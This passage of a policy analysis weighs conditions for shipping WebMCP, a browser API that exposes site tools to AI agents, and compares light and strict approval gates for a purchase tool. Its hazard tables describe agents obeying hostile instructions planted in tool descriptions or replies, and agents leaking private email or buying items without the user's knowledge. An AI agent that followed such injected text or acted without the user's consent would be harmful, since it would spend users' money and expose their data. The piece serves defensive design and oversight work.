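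Benefit is also hard to measure, because a site can register a tool that no agent ever uses. Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP at Shopify, has asked for a way to answer "Did the user achieve what they were trying to do?" Farolino replied in August that such reporting should cover agents generally, not just WebMCP (W3C minutes). That may be the better design, but without some such measure, Google could have millions of registrations when it asks to ship WebMCP and still have little idea how often the tools help.

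### Keeping a person in charge

The Community Group's charter already has a condition on human oversight. It covers "human-in-the-loop workflows where the user maintains visibility and remains in control". A week before the charter took effect, the group resolved that WebMCP would focus on such uses "initially".

By the following May, Cloudflare had added experimental support for WebMCP to Browser Run, which runs Chrome on a server with no visible window. In August, Farolino told the TAG that WebMCP can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser. He is right, so nobody can test whether the charter's goal has been met.

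A Working Group charter could require that certain calls, including purchases, never finish without a person's approval, and that the group's tests prove it. Members could then formally object if the specification advanced without those tests.

A user may be talking to a remote agent on their phone while the browser runs on a distant server, where they can't see its prompts. The group has discussed sending the user a link in such cases. If the request can't reach anyone, the purchase should fail. That would rule out some useful automation, but a shop that wants fully automatic orders can offer them through its own server.

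Other risks depend on what the agent does with information, which no charter for a page interface can control. Google's documentation already recommends protections to agent makers, but Hofmann wants small developers to be able to comply with the specification too. A simple duty, such as never calling an unlabelled tool without asking, would be more realistic than requiring every developer to run a second model that checks the first.

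James Garbutt, an independent member of the group, pointed out in December that software can already inject its own code into a page. A careless agent could get around WebMCP's rules that way. Browser makers can still control what their own agents do and which extensions they distribute. When Google requested the trial, its extension store had about nine well-rated extensions with WebMCP in their names. Google could have tested them all against a published set of attacks. That wouldn't have covered ChatGPT's browser, where OpenAI decides which checks to apply.

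### How the conditions compare

Here is how the conditions do on four of the five criteria. The ratings are an editorial judgement.

| Condition | Early enough? | Can outsiders test it? | Covers the agent? | Can the vendor still withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and agent questions before a trial | Yes | They can see that it exists, but not whether it is complete | Yes | Yes; no sites depend on it yet |
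| Forms first | Yes, if it applies to the trial | Yes | No | Yes; the forms still work for people |
| Read-only tools first | Yes, if it applies to the trial | Only by catching false labels | Partly; it limits honest mistakes | Yes; no purchases depend on it |
| A control behind every tool | Yes, if it applies to the trial | They can test whether the control exists, but not easily how good it is | No | Yes; people still have a working page |
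| Confirmation by the browser | Yes, if it applies to the trial | Yes, with automated tests and user studies | Partly; an agent can still click buttons itself | Makes no difference |
| Second engine before default release | Not for sites in the trial | Yes | No | Less easily, once two engines have it |
| Charter terms on oversight | Not if the trial comes first | Yes, if the terms are specific | Only agents that follow the standard | Makes no difference |
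| Duties on agent makers | Yes, if agreed before the trial | Partly, with published attacks | Yes | Each maker can switch off its own agent |

The remaining criterion, binding whoever can release the capability, is the hardest to meet because none of these conditions would stop Google unless Google accepted it. The most direct way to enforce them would be for Blink's API owners to refuse approval until engineers had met them. The API owners already have that power, and the four requests they made after the Prompt API's release show they are willing to ask for more than a completed form.

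Even that would bind only Chromium's own releases, and not ChatGPT's browser.

### Two gates for `placeOrder`

Suppose the API owners had adopted either a light gate or a strict one before Google requested its trial. Under the light gate, the designers must first publish a threat model and answer the agent questions, and the browser must ask the user before any call to a tool that isn't labelled read-only. The strict gate includes every condition in the table. Under it, JavaScript tools can only read, anything that changes an account goes through a visible form, and sites can't use `toolautosubmit` to remove the final click.

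This is how each gate would probably have handled the tool's six hazards:

| What could go wrong | Light gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| A description or reply contains hostile instructions | The agent may obey, but the user has to approve an order | The same, and the agent's maker has to test it against known attacks |
| The tool asks for a date of birth it doesn't need | The user can see it in the browser's question | The user can see it in the form |
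| The tool starts a subscription instead of placing one order | Not prevented | Not prevented; an ordinary form can do this too |
| An advertiser's script replaces the tool | Not prevented if the script labels its tool read-only | Not reliably prevented; the script can also change the form |
| The agent copies private email into the gift note | The user may notice before approving | The user may notice in the form, and the agent's maker has to test for it |
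| The agent buys the lamp without the user knowing | Prevented if the shop labels the tool honestly | Prevented if the shop labels its tools honestly |

The light gate would have delayed the trial by up to three months and changed little of WebMCP's design. It would have most affected the user who only asked whether the lamp could arrive by Friday. That user would have been asked about an order they hadn't requested and could have refused it.

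The strict gate would have changed much more. The shop would have had to sell through an HTML form, so customers without an agent would have kept a usable checkout. But the group would have had to finish the declarative API first, and in November an unofficial guide to WebMCP still described it as something people were exploring. The default release would then have had to wait for Mozilla. According to Farolino, Mozilla specifically supports the imperative API, so requiring the declarative one first might have discouraged Mozilla, the browser vendor most likely to join.

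Neither gate deals well with the replaced tool, because the advertiser's script runs as the shop's own code. A threat model might have led the designers to a defence such as letting a shop lock its list of tools before outside scripts run. The shop can also already keep advertisers' scripts off its checkout page.

The strict gate also has less effect if the shop runs an MCP server, because an agent could order the lamp through that server without using the browser.

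nekuda's benchmark suggests a compromise. WebMCP made agents more reliable at answering questions about a site, but not at transactions. If independent tests confirm that, Google could apply the light gate to read-only tools and the strict one to purchases, and users would get most of the gain in reliability straight away. Purchases would cost more to automate in the meantime, because agents would have to keep working through the page.
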